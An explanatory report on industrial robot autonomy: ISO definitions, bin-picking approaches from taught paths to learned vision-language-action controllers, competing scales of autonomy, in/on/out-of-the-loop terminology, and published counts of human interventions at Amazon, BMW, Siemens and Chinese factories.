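# Autonomous industrial robots and meaningful human intervention

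## What is an industrial robot, and what does it do without a person?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine with several moving axes, usually an arm, that handles, joins or works material in industrial production. Such robots weld car bodies, feed presses, stack boxes and pack goods. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reports that a record 5 million were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, 354,000 of them in China, and IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Of the new robots, 59% went to handling and machine tending and 16% to welding and soldering, according to an article on the same data in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, *Global industrial robot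 stock crosses 5 million mark*.

Robots also work outside industry, in hospitals, warehouses, shops and fields. IFR (2026) reports that makers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, up 24%, with 117,000 of them in transport and logistics. Humanoid robots get most of the press but are still few. The Romanian outlet DCNews reported in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, and many of those went to buyers who wanted training data for AI models more than labour. These figures don't show how many robots repeat a fixed movement and how many work out their own.

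### What the standard means by a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a shared vocabulary for robot engineers, ISO 8373. The third edition, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, manipulates things or positions them. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. A machine must therefore have some independence from people to count as a robot. An arm that a person steers from a distance, movement by movement, does not qualify, and ISO classes it as a "robotic device". The definition doesn't specify how much autonomy a robot needs, but a note suggests judging the degree by the quality of the machine's decision-making and its independence from humans. Scales of autonomy are used to make this kind of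 judgment.

ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that is programmable in three or more axes, is either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and is used for automation in an industrial environment. The definition does not include the word "autonomy". A service robot is used personally or professionally to perform useful tasks for humans or equipment, such as cleaning, inspection or carrying things. The difference is in how the robot is used, so the same arm could be an industrial robot in a bakery plant and a service robot in a restaurant kitchen. ISO puts medical robots in a separate class, though in everyday usage surgical robots are often counted as service robots.

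### Automation and autonomy

"Automatic" and "autonomous" both describe machines that run without a person directly controlling them, and people often confuse the two. Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers*, quotes a 2011 US Department of Defense report that distinguishes them clearly. An automatic system follows a path that somebody else has given it and corrects small disturbances on the way, but it cannot work out the path from a goal. An autonomous system directs itself toward a goal, within laws and strategies that govern its behaviour. Moniz then counts industrial robots as autonomous because they act without direct control. This blurs the distinction, because an arm that repeats the same weld all day also acts without direct control, even though it makes no choices.

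Other authors define automation and autonomy differently. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reserve "automation" for fixed rules with deterministic outcomes. Their example is the Unimate, an early factory robot that ran sequences engineers had programmed beforehand. Operators watched it run, and people could override it by changing the code or stepping in physically. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats autonomy as a range that begins with simple pre-programmed tasks. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Under either definition, a person fixes some of a robot's steps in advance and the robot may choose others from what it senses, even within one movement. For example, a robot may choose how to pick up a part and then set it down at a spot that a programmer fixed in advance.

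### One bin, three ways of emptying it

In bin picking, for example, a robot has to take loose parts out of a container one at a time and hand them to the next machine. The parts lie at every angle and are partly buried.

When a robot follows a taught path, a person has decided almost everything it does, and each cycle is the same as the last. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft of the next edition of its robotics vocabulary, describes the usual method, teach programming. The programmer moves the arm by hand to the positions it should reach, or drives it there with a hand-held control unit called a pendant. If the programmer fixes only those positions, the controller works out the route between them. Under what the draft calls continuous path control, the programmer also fixes the route, and the robot works out only how to turn its joints to follow it.

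A taught path repeats the same movements, so it is useless for a bin of loose parts, where each part lies in a different place. Someone has to remove this uncertainty before the robot moves, either by laying the parts out in a tray or by building a feeder that does so. If a part has slipped in its tray, the gripper closes on nothing, and the program continues unless a sensor checks for this.

The next step is a robot that uses a camera and hand-written rules to find and grasp parts. *Automatic Grasp Pose Generation for Parallel Jaw Grippers* (2021) describes a typical system. A 3D camera records the scene, software compares it with stored templates to find the position and orientation of each part, and a search routine picks a grasp that the arm can reach without hitting anything. Users previously had to define the possible grasps by hand for each type of part, but the paper's algorithm generates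 them from the part's geometry. With these grasps, the robot succeeded in 91% of its attempts while emptying 25 bins of ring screws.

A recent version of the idea shows how much the rules can settle. Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2026), in *Pickalo*, prepare a large set of candidate grasps for each object offline. During operation the software gives every candidate grasp g a score:

S(g) = w₁·S_align + w₂·S_yaw + w₃·S_conf + w₄·S_height

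The four terms raise a grasp's score when the gripper comes straight down, the wrist has to turn little, the cameras have confirmed the part's position, and the part is near the top of the pile. Their weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1. The robot then works down the ranking and takes the first grasp that leads to no collision. In half-hour runs on densely filled bins, it reached up to 600 picks an hour, with 96 to 99% of grasps succeeding. Neural networks find the parts in the camera image, but the choice among grasps follows hand-written rules that a person can read.

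No one can predict which part such a robot will pick next, because that depends on how the parts fell. But its grasp will come from a list that people can inspect and edit, and an engineer can repeat the calculation afterwards to see why one grasp ranked above another. The robot is therefore less predictable than one that follows a taught path, but predictable enough for most purposes.

Rule-based picking breaks down when only a few, awkwardly placed parts remain in the bin. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and several research institutes, lists the ways it gets stuck: the camera software overlooks a part or misjudges how it lies, or every grasp on the list is blocked. A person often has to fix the problem. Engineers use the term "exception" for a situation that the robot cannot resolve alone and passes to a person. In trials with three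 automotive parts, the rule-based system alone reached a bin clearance rate of 50.9%.

Töper and colleagues raised this to 100% by adding a neural network that proposes a new grasp when the listed ones fail. If the software knows how the part lies, it adds the new grasp to the list and keeps score. For a grasp with k successes in n attempts, and p = k/n, it computes the upper end of a 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96):

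p_o = [p + z²/2n + z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The robot tries the grasp with the highest p_o first. Grasps that are untried or have never failed have a p_o of 1. A grasp that has worked nine times out of ten has a p_o of about 0.98, so the robot will try a new grasp before returning to that one. The rule is easy to understand, but its results depend on what has happened in the bin so far, and after a few weeks the list may include grasps that no engineer approved. The paper presents the system's ability to commission itself "without human oversight" as a gain, which it surely is for throughput.

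Some robots use a learned controller instead of a list of grasps. One kind, the vision-language-action model, is a neural network that has learned from examples to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to pick a transparent bag of accessories out of a pile, tuck it into a gap in a cardboard package and press it flat so that the box would close.

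People still decided a great deal beforehand. The team fixed the box and the bin in place and controlled the lighting. It chose the sequence of moves and left out two that human packers use, shaking the bag and curling it, because they were hard to demonstrate by remote control or hard for the model to reproduce. The team then recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, by steering the arms through a virtual-reality headset. It reviewed them by hand, discarded the faulty ones, and used the rest to adapt a model that already had general training. Without written instructions for these choices, the model determined as the arms moved where to grip a bag, when to push one away from the wall of the bin first, and when a stray cable needed another push.

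The results fell short of the team's expectations. In the two final trials without simplifications, 65% of the failed attempts left some of the bag's contents on top of the product, and 23% carried off more than one bag. Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures into types by watching the robot fail, and traced many to cameras with a poor view. With a scored list of grasps, by contrast, an engineer can at least check the blocked cases on paper.

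Makers of such systems are building planning into them. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a picking model from the robotics company Sereact in which one part of the software generates several possible futures, another scores them, and the robot commits to the best. This resembles the ranking in *Pickalo*, but the scoring part has learned from industrial data, so it has no written term for "near the top of the pile" that an engineer could look up or reweight.

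People can predict mainly a learned controller's success rate, and only for conditions like those of the test. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several learned controllers on the same small arm. They succeeded in 70 to 95% of attempts at moving a pen but only 0 to 10% of attempts at sorting by colour. With 20 attempts per task, these rates are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be chance, and someone who had seen only the pen task would have guessed wrong about the sorting. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports trials with an industrial-type UR5 arm, adds that the whole loop from sensing to movement has to stay consistent with the set-up on which the model learned. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) attributes the shortfall in performance to scarce industrial data, heavy computing needs and too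 little attention to deployment in the models' design. Money and time may well solve these problems, and better models would fail less often, but a bystander could not predict what the arm will do next from a higher success rate alone.

### The people around the robot

The designer develops the arm and its control software, generally without knowing where it will be used. The integrator turns it into a working installation, with a gripper, cameras, fences and a program for the task. In the 2021 ISO edition, the operator is the person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation; in the 2025 draft, the operator also changes parameters and programs. The maintenance worker gets closer to the machine than anyone else, often when it is not behaving normally. A supervisor watches one or more robots, often from another room, and acts when something goes wrong. Bystanders, such as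 a cleaner, a truck driver or a patient in a hospital corridor, have no task with the robot but are within its reach.

Learned controllers disrupt this division of labour somewhat. ISO calls the person who prepares the robot's program the task programmer, but in the Siemens trial much of that role fell to the people who wore the headset and the people who decided which recordings to keep. They have a large influence on the robot's behaviour, but none of them could trace it to a specific line of code.

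### Ordinary control and safety functions

Everything described so far, from the taught path to the vision-language-action model, is ordinary control. It carries out the robot's task, and its failure usually means a dropped part or an idle machine. A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping the arm when a scanner detects somebody too close is one safety function, and holding the arm to a reduced speed, 250 millimetres per second in ISO's draft, is another. Under the draft, a function is "safety-rated" only if it has a specified safety-related performance. *Pickalo*'s success rate of 96 to 99% is excellent for picking screws but would be far too low for a device that keeps an arm away from someone's head.

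Engineers try to keep the safety system separate from the software that decides what the robot does, so that a picking model's mistakes don't hurt anyone. This separation protects people from the arm, but it does not improve the robot's decisions. A safety scanner detects a leg in the wrong place, but not two bags in one box, a wrong part going into a gearbox, or a delivery robot parked across a fire exit. A person has to notice these errors, understand what went wrong and correct them.

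### What an intervention is worth

An intervention is an act by which a person changes, corrects or stops what a robot is doing. Intervening raises few questions when the robot follows a taught path, because the person knows what it was supposed to do next. It can be harder in more complex installations. Moniz warned more than a decade ago that as the interfaces between people and machines grow in number and complexity, "the capacities of human intervention can become limited". *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, from the industry body IFR, says that AI-driven autonomy makes human oversight both more complex and more necessary.

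A bin-picking robot that clears its own deadlocks calls a person less often, and whoever comes has had less practice. If the robot picks 600 parts an hour, it spends six seconds on each, so a supervisor who looks up at an odd movement may find it already finished. Someone who stops a learned controller in the middle of a grasp may not be able to tell whether it was about to make a mistake or recover from one. Companies and lawmakers still rely on a person who can step in, so it matters how useful that person's intervention is when it has become rare, late or ill-informed.

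## How are degrees of autonomy told apart?

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that describes how a task is divided between the robot and the person. Engineers, doctors and market analysts have all drawn up such scales, but not all of them measure the same thing. Some measure how much say a person keeps in each decision, while others measure how hard a job the robot can do or how long it runs before someone has to attend to it. The same robot can therefore correctly be rated level 1 on one scale and level 2 on another.

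*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), like ISO, defines autonomy as a robot's independence from human guidance, which leaves open who chooses the objectives. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. Industrial and household robots have both gained mostly in self-sufficiency. The robotic vacuum cleaner used as an example in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) takes over the decision about when and where to vacuum, but its owner still decides that the floor should be clean.

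### Ten levels of deciding

The best-known scale comes from underwater work. In the 1970s people worked at depth either as divers, at considerable risk, or through remotely steered vehicles with clumsy arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator and a computer could divide the control of such a vehicle, and set out ten levels. Later authors usually quote them in a condensed form, roughly as follows:

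1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. The computer offers a shortlist.
4. The computer recommends one action.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then reports to the person.
8. The computer acts and reports only on request.
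9. The computer acts and reports only what its program selects.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

For someone who may have to intervene, the biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the robot does nothing without the person's approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. The scale doesn't specify how long the person has to do so. If a bin-picking robot works fast, a supervisor who can veto every grasp would be little better able to intervene than one who is told about it afterwards.

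The ladder's levels also describe different things. The lower levels concern the advice a person gets, the middle ones concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the machine has acted. A robot that makes no recommendations but reports everything it does therefore has no obvious place on the ladder.

### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single ladder no longer describes the whole task. A machine might gather and interpret all the information and leave the decision to a person, or gather none and only carry out what a person decided. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give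 designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work and doesn't simply remove it.

Researchers still use both tools together. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, rates two of the four functions, deciding and acting, on a ten-point scale. At level 4 the robot proposes a decision that the person may replace with another, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto its decision.

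Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, adapted the approach to robots. For each level, they record whether the person, the robot or both perform each of three functions: sensing, planning and acting. Their levels run from manual work through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, to full autonomy.

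Two levels in the middle of their framework have the same division of functions and differ only in who starts an intervention. Under "shared control with human initiative", the person watches and steps in on seeing trouble. Under "shared control with robot initiative", the robot calls for help. A supervisor who watches misses what happens while looking elsewhere, whereas one who waits for calls misses every fault that the robot doesn't detect. For example, an arm that has no check for picking up two bags instead of one won't call for help when it does so.

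### Levels for cars and surgeons

The best-known scale is SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that grades road vehicles on six levels. At levels 0 to 2 a person drives or constantly supervises the car. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the system requests it. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe condition without help, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a competent human could.

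Below level 5, a level applies only within the system's "operational design domain", SAE's term for the conditions its makers designed it to handle. These may include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the domain. A shuttle that drives itself around one campus at walking pace can be at level 4, while a car that handles motorways across a continent but needs a driver to supervise it is at level 2.

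Factory robots have operating domains too, though brochures seldom use the term. In the Siemens packaging trial, the learned controller could be expected to work alone only with a fixed bin and controlled lighting. Moving the bin half a metre could take the arm outside its operating domain, and the arm will keep running unless something detects the change.

Medicine had no such scale when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed one to stimulate discussion. It also has six levels:

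- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands. A surgical robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements belongs here, because the output is still the movement the surgeon wanted.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the robot gives mechanical guidance, for instance by holding a tool within set limits, while the person keeps continuous control.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. Control has become a series of separate commands.
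- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the system works out strategies, and a person selects or approves one.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs whole operations without a person, which in 2017 was science fiction.

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the clearest on the scale, since it depends on something an observer can see. Level 3 is less clear because one of its examples is a powered leg prosthesis that adjusts itself without the wearer's direct attention, and a wearer who isn't paying attention can hardly be approving strategies. Yang and colleagues also hold that the physician still has significant control at levels 1 to 4, because the robot essentially does what the physician commands and only the amount of detail varies. This overstates the physician's control at level 4.

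SurgRob's *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017) found the proposal very much in line with IEC 60601-4-1, a newly published technical report on medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy.

### Newer scales for factory robots and humanoids

In 2025 analysts brought the car scale's idea of numbered levels to industry. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes levels ranging from single-purpose machines to robots capable of any task. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *The five level robotics autonomy framework* (2025), level 0 is scripted motion without cameras or machine learning, and level 1 is picking and placing with a camera and basic image recognition. The consultancy BCG also has five levels, but starts at level 1 with automation already widely used in industry and puts visual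 perception at level 2, so a camera-guided bin-picking robot would have a different level on each scale.

The mismatch in numbering is easy to fix. A bigger limitation is that both scales grade what the robot can do, and readers can't work out from that what the people around it still have to do. According to TBPN Digest, the heavy scripted arms at level 0, the least autonomous on the scale, need light curtains and constant human oversight, and many plants switch them off over lunch rather than leave them running unattended.

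Chinese standards bodies have been the most active on humanoid robots. China Daily (2025) described a framework that grades humanoids from L1 to L5 on four capabilities: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution and performance, and collaboration and interaction. These nearly match the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, but the framework merges the two information functions and adds collaboration and interaction. A series of national standards approved for development in April 2025 covers similar subjects, including perception, decision-making and planning, motion control and task execution, as Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reported. One national standard, GB/T 45579-2025, grades only a robot's vision, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-led standard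 fills global void in robot vision evaluation* (2025).

Learned controllers raise a further problem, because an owner can load a new model into an old arm overnight, which may change its behaviour without changing its body. Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* describes a pair of scales that could address this. Levels L1 to L4 cover the humanoid robot, including how it moves and works, and levels G1 to G5 cover the "embodied intelligence" that drives it, including the type of data behind the model. A draft standard from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, *人形机器人数据集应用 第 1 部分* (2025), grades the datasets for training household humanoids. This is sensible because the recordings shape much of what a learned controller does, though a good dataset doesn't guarantee a good controller.

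*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) instead offers a framework for assessing readiness, which is separate from independence because a model can be ready for a factory on account of a person standing by.

None of these scales has been generally adopted. RTHK (2026) reported in August that a Chinese draft plan includes standard methods for grading humanoids. At the time, more than 100 standards for such robots were in development or preliminary research in China and abroad.

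No-Till Farmer's *Know what you want when it comes to autonomy* describes a framework that grades field robots partly by the time between human interventions. At the level just below the top, up to three days can pass. At level 5, the gap exceeds three days, and the robots also learn from experience and from one another. A buyer can check these intervals against a logbook, unlike a label such as "high autonomy". But the logbook omits interventions that should have happened and did not, so a robot that spends two days weeding the wrong field without a visit would still score very well.

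### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe a robot's autonomy with a phrase instead of a number. A person is "in the loop" when the robot cannot act until the person has decided on or approved the action. A person is "on the loop" when the robot acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A person is "out of the loop" when the robot acts and nobody can step in. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop and level 10 puts the person out of it. Levels 6 to 9 count as on the loop, though at level 9 the person may hear of an action only if the software selects it for a report.

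The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are ambiguous because a robot's work involves several loops. In a picking robot, the controller corrects the joints many times a second, and the software chooses a new grasp every few seconds. A shift leader may change the order of work every few hours, and an engineer may retrain the model every few months. Nobody is in the loop that corrects the joints, but a supervisor may be on the loop that chooses grasps. The shift leader is in the loop that sets the order of work, and the engineer is in the loop that retrains the model. A company that advertises a "human in the loop" could therefore truthfully mean the engineer who retrains the model every few months.

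Terms such as "in the loop" also don't specify what the person contributes. A surgeon who guides every movement of an instrument is in the loop, and so is a worker who presses "confirm" for every box. Language models have made the person's contribution even less clear. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) includes under teleoperation an arrangement in which a language model translates the operator's high-level commands into the robot's low-level actions. The model therefore determines much of how the robot carries out an order.

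"On the loop" covers an even wider range. It can mean one person watching one robot continuously, or one person supervising thirty robots with a screen that alerts them when something has gone wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs in which automation gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* notes that greater autonomy lets workers neglect a robot for longer. A delivery robot can receive orders at intervals and work without human oversight between them. Its supervisor keeps the same job title throughout, but is on the loop at those intervals and out of it the rest of the time.

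Researchers who study operators also use "out of the loop" for people who are formally in charge but have lost track of what the machine is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses "out-of-the-loop performance problems" in this sense. Someone whose official role places them on the loop can therefore still be out of it.

### Four robots on four functions

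The table below grades four common robots on the functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues. A 0 means people perform the function, a 1 means people and the robot both contribute, and a 2 means the robot performs it alone. The welding arm follows a taught path behind a fence. The mobile robot carries goods around a warehouse. The picking arm sends difficult cases to a person in another building. The surgical robot scales down the surgeon's hand movements and does nothing by itself. The grades are rough and would vary by model and site.

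| Robot | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced welding arm | 0: it senses its own joints but not the parts | 0: people worked out where the parts would lie | 0: people taught the path | 2: it welds alone | 2 |
| Mobile warehouse robot | 2: it scans its surroundings | 2: it locates itself and any obstacles | 1: people set jobs and closed areas, the robot picks the route | 2: it drives alone | 7 |
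| Remotely supervised picking arm | 2: its cameras record the bin | 1: a person interprets unclear images | 1: the robot picks most grasps, a person settles the exceptions | 2: it moves alone | 6 |
| Surgical robot | 1: its camera supplies the picture, the surgeon directs it | 0: the surgeon reads the picture | 0: the surgeon decides | 1: the surgeon moves, the robot scales the movement | 2 |

The welding arm and the surgical robot both score 2, but people control them very differently. The surgeon guides the instrument throughout the operation, while nobody guides the welding arm during a weld. If the person in charge looks away for a minute, the surgical instrument should stay where it is, but the welding arm will finish the seam. The surgeon corrects the robot as part of every movement, whereas the welding arm's operator has to stop the line and perhaps call a programmer.

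Even four separate grades leave out some differences. The welding arm and the surgical robot both get a 0 for decisions, although people made the welding decisions months before and the surgeon makes hers as she operates. A 1 can mean that person and machine work on the same thing at the same time, as when the surgeon moves and the robot scales her movements, or that they take turns, as the picking arm and its remote helper do. Engineers call the first sharing control and the second trading control. When control is traded, somebody who wasn't involved a moment ago has to work out what is going on.

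The functions of a learned controller are hard to grade separately. Some vision-language-action models do everything within a single network, so there may be no boundary between analysis and decision. An engineer could still give all four functions a single grade, but that would lose the advantage of distinguishing them.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting people's roles alongside the level of autonomy. Under its proposal, hospitals would report what the robot can sense, plan or execute, what the AI can recommend, and how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input. They would also report who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Accountability is the item most often missing when only a level of autonomy is given, and a hospital or factory could state who holds it in one line.

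### Objections to levels

Many critics think that autonomy belongs to a task in an environment, so a machine itself has no level of autonomy. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* takes a precise version of this view from the theorist Castelfranchi. If agent aᵢ depends on agent aⱼ to complete a task T, then aᵢ is not autonomous from aⱼ with respect to T, though it may be autonomous from aⱼ in other tasks. A claim that a robot is autonomous is therefore incomplete unless it names the task and the person the robot is autonomous from.

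In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants who directed several household robots mostly chose full autonomy for vacuuming and tidying toys. Some switched to semi-autonomy for throwing out rubbish, a job of similar physical difficulty, because a person sometimes had to confirm that an object was rubbish. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes an assistive system whose user picks one of three levels from a menu: steering a robot with eye movements, selecting a landmark for it to drive to, or only signalling which food or drink they want.

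Defenders of levels can accept most of this objection. The framework of Beer and colleagues starts from the task, and SAE's scale includes operating domains for this reason. The objection applies to the single number in a sales presentation, but not to a grade for one robot doing one task under stated conditions.

Critics also object to picturing autonomy as a ladder, with the person in charge at the bottom and the machine in charge at the top, because it suggests that any control the robot gains is lost by the person. Even *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which uses four dimensions, describes human involvement falling as robotic autonomy rises. Yet a surgeon whose robot scales down her movements has both more help from the machine and finer control than a surgeon with a plain scalpel. The person and the robot can also both lose control of a job, as when the robot gets stuck and its supervisor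 can't tell why.

However, the ladder is accurate for a single decision at a single moment, because the robot either waits for approval or doesn't, regardless of its interface. The objection applies when someone adds up many such decisions and treats the total as a measure of how much control people have left.

Levels also leave out consequences, so a robot that moves towels can have the same grade as one that moves drums of acid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that level 3 on their own scale can mean very different things for a home-assistive robot and a surgical one, and that the range of tasks, environments and risks in medicine is practically limitless. Parasuraman and colleagues deal with risk separately. After picking a level for each function, the designer checks how it affects people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, then considers how reliable the automation is and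 how serious its errors would be. This seems better, because a grade that mixed independence with danger could be high for either reason. But it only works if people carry out the later steps, whose results are harder to pass on than a number.

Levels of automation are useful to a designer if they predict how people will perform, and the hardest objection to answer is that they may not. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is hopeful that intermediate levels keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation better and have fewer problems when they must take over. Replying to David Kaber, who co-wrote that study, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from what researchers observe. Kaber's agreement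 gives the doubt some weight, because he helped build the scales. Jamieson and Skraaning want the field to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real operating environments. The levels remain a good vocabulary for describing how designers meant to divide the work, but they don't show how much a supervisor actually does, which someone has to observe and count.

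## How much human intervention is left in practice?

Most published counts of human work around robots come from the companies that build or run them. The counts are patchy and often based on different definitions, but they all show people doing a good deal more than pressing a stop button.

### What people still do

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that push goods into fabric shelves in a large Amazon warehouse. Before the robots handle anything, a worker takes items out of a plastic tote, checks them for damage, holds back liquids and anything else the robots can't take, and lays the rest on a conveyor. One worker feeds three robots this way. People also deal with whatever the robots drop or damage. The team wants the robots to run without anyone having to clear a jam, restart a subsystem or "jog" a robot (move it a short distance by manual control).

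Loading the machine is also the main job left for people on an electric-motor line in South Korea. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the line's two-armed robot, which inserts and solders cables, using learned controllers for the steps that vary from motor to motor. A worker comes by every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors, and in between tests the motors and runs another machine.

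Plus One Robotics, which makes vision software for parcel-picking robots, has remote supervisors called "crew chiefs" who step in to get a robot working again. They are available at any hour, as Robotics 24/7 reported. The company's chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that people step in only for exceptions, such as a crushed box or an oddly shaped parcel, though he was describing his own company's product. Amazon's tactile picking robot passes the items it can't handle to human workers, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), so the workers do that part of the job themselves.

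Learned controllers also need people to train them. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* describes how engineers in the Siemens trial repeatedly ran the robot, analysed its failures, recorded new demonstrations aimed at those failures, and retrained the model. At a Dongfeng car plant in southern China, 11 humanoids practise moving bins and sorting parts under an instructor in a separate area of 200 square metres, according to *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*, from the state-run outlet People's Daily Online. An intervention rate measured during a production shift doesn't include these hours of training, because they come before the shift starts.

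*Eluna* (2026) describes a software agent that monitors robotic conveyors in a warehouse. Operators used to read the dashboards, look up the right procedure and coordinate the repair. The agent now does the reading and looking up, and from roughly 8,000 triggers it has produced 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. It has taken over much of the diagnosis, but people still do the repairs.

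### What companies have measured

An intervention rate can mean two quite different things. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as a share of time:

ρ_int = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/T) · Σₜ I[mₜ = 1]

Here N is the number of trials, T is the number of time steps in each, and I[mₜ = 1] equals 1 during an intervention, such as a stop or a request for help. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the robot maker Tommoro Robotics, instead uses the mean time between interventions, MTBI = T/K, where T is now the length of the run in seconds and K is the number of interventions. A robot that needs one ten-minute intervention a day has the same ρ_int as one that needs sixty ten-second interventions a day, but the second interrupts people sixty times as often.

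Tommoro tested its humanoid on a logistics task in hour-long runs and recorded an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator stopped the run. The mean time between interventions was 137.4 seconds, compared with 46.1 seconds for π0.5, a competing vision-language-action model. In early experiments, the team had also noticed that models with high success rates in single trials deteriorated quickly when the task repeated, because each cycle began with a slightly messier scene than the last. Success rates from single trials, with the scene reset each time, are therefore a poor guide to how often a person must intervene.

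In a much larger count at Amazon, Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 stowing attempts, all checked by human observers. The robots succeeded in 85.86% of them. In another 9.31% they failed but kept hold of the item and returned it to the queue, which lost only time. The remaining 4.83% were defects: 3.77% dropped something on the floor, 0.24% damaged something, and the rest had other faults, such as an item left hanging out of its bin. A person had to deal with the drops and damage. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, close to the 243 that people managed on the same floor. At that rate, even a small percentage of drops and damage creates regular work for someone.

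The Korean motor line did better, but on a narrower task and in a single run of 5 hours and 10 minutes. The robot made 108 motors with three soldered cables each, and 2 of the 324 cables came loose. A worker repaired each cable in about 47 seconds, and the two repairs together added 0.5% to the production time. The robot's maker, Neuromeka, ran the test in its own factory.

Humanoid robots in car plants have been publicized more than they have been measured. Figure AI's Figure 02 robot loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention as a human pausing or resetting the robot, and sets a goal of zero per shift. It reports that the robot ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, but it doesn't give the number of interventions. BMW Group confirms that the robot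 helped build more than 30,000 cars.

Outside reporting suggests some caution about the company's claims. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive boasted of a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations" at BMW. A BMW spokesperson then told Fortune (2025) that a robot had practised only outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot was now doing one limited chore during production. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, the people around the robot moved between tasks and handled deviations outside its assigned task. This was also human intervention, but it would count under Figure's definition only if somebody paused or reset the robot.

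Two news articles give success rates for robots in Chinese factories, but neither mentions an independent check or how many of the failures needed a person. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen Kuavo humanoids at the car-parts maker ZhaoFeng ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. They took 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. According to 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*, four AgiBot robots checked tablets in a Nanchang factory for an eight-hour shift, at 310 units an hour and a success rate above 99.9%.

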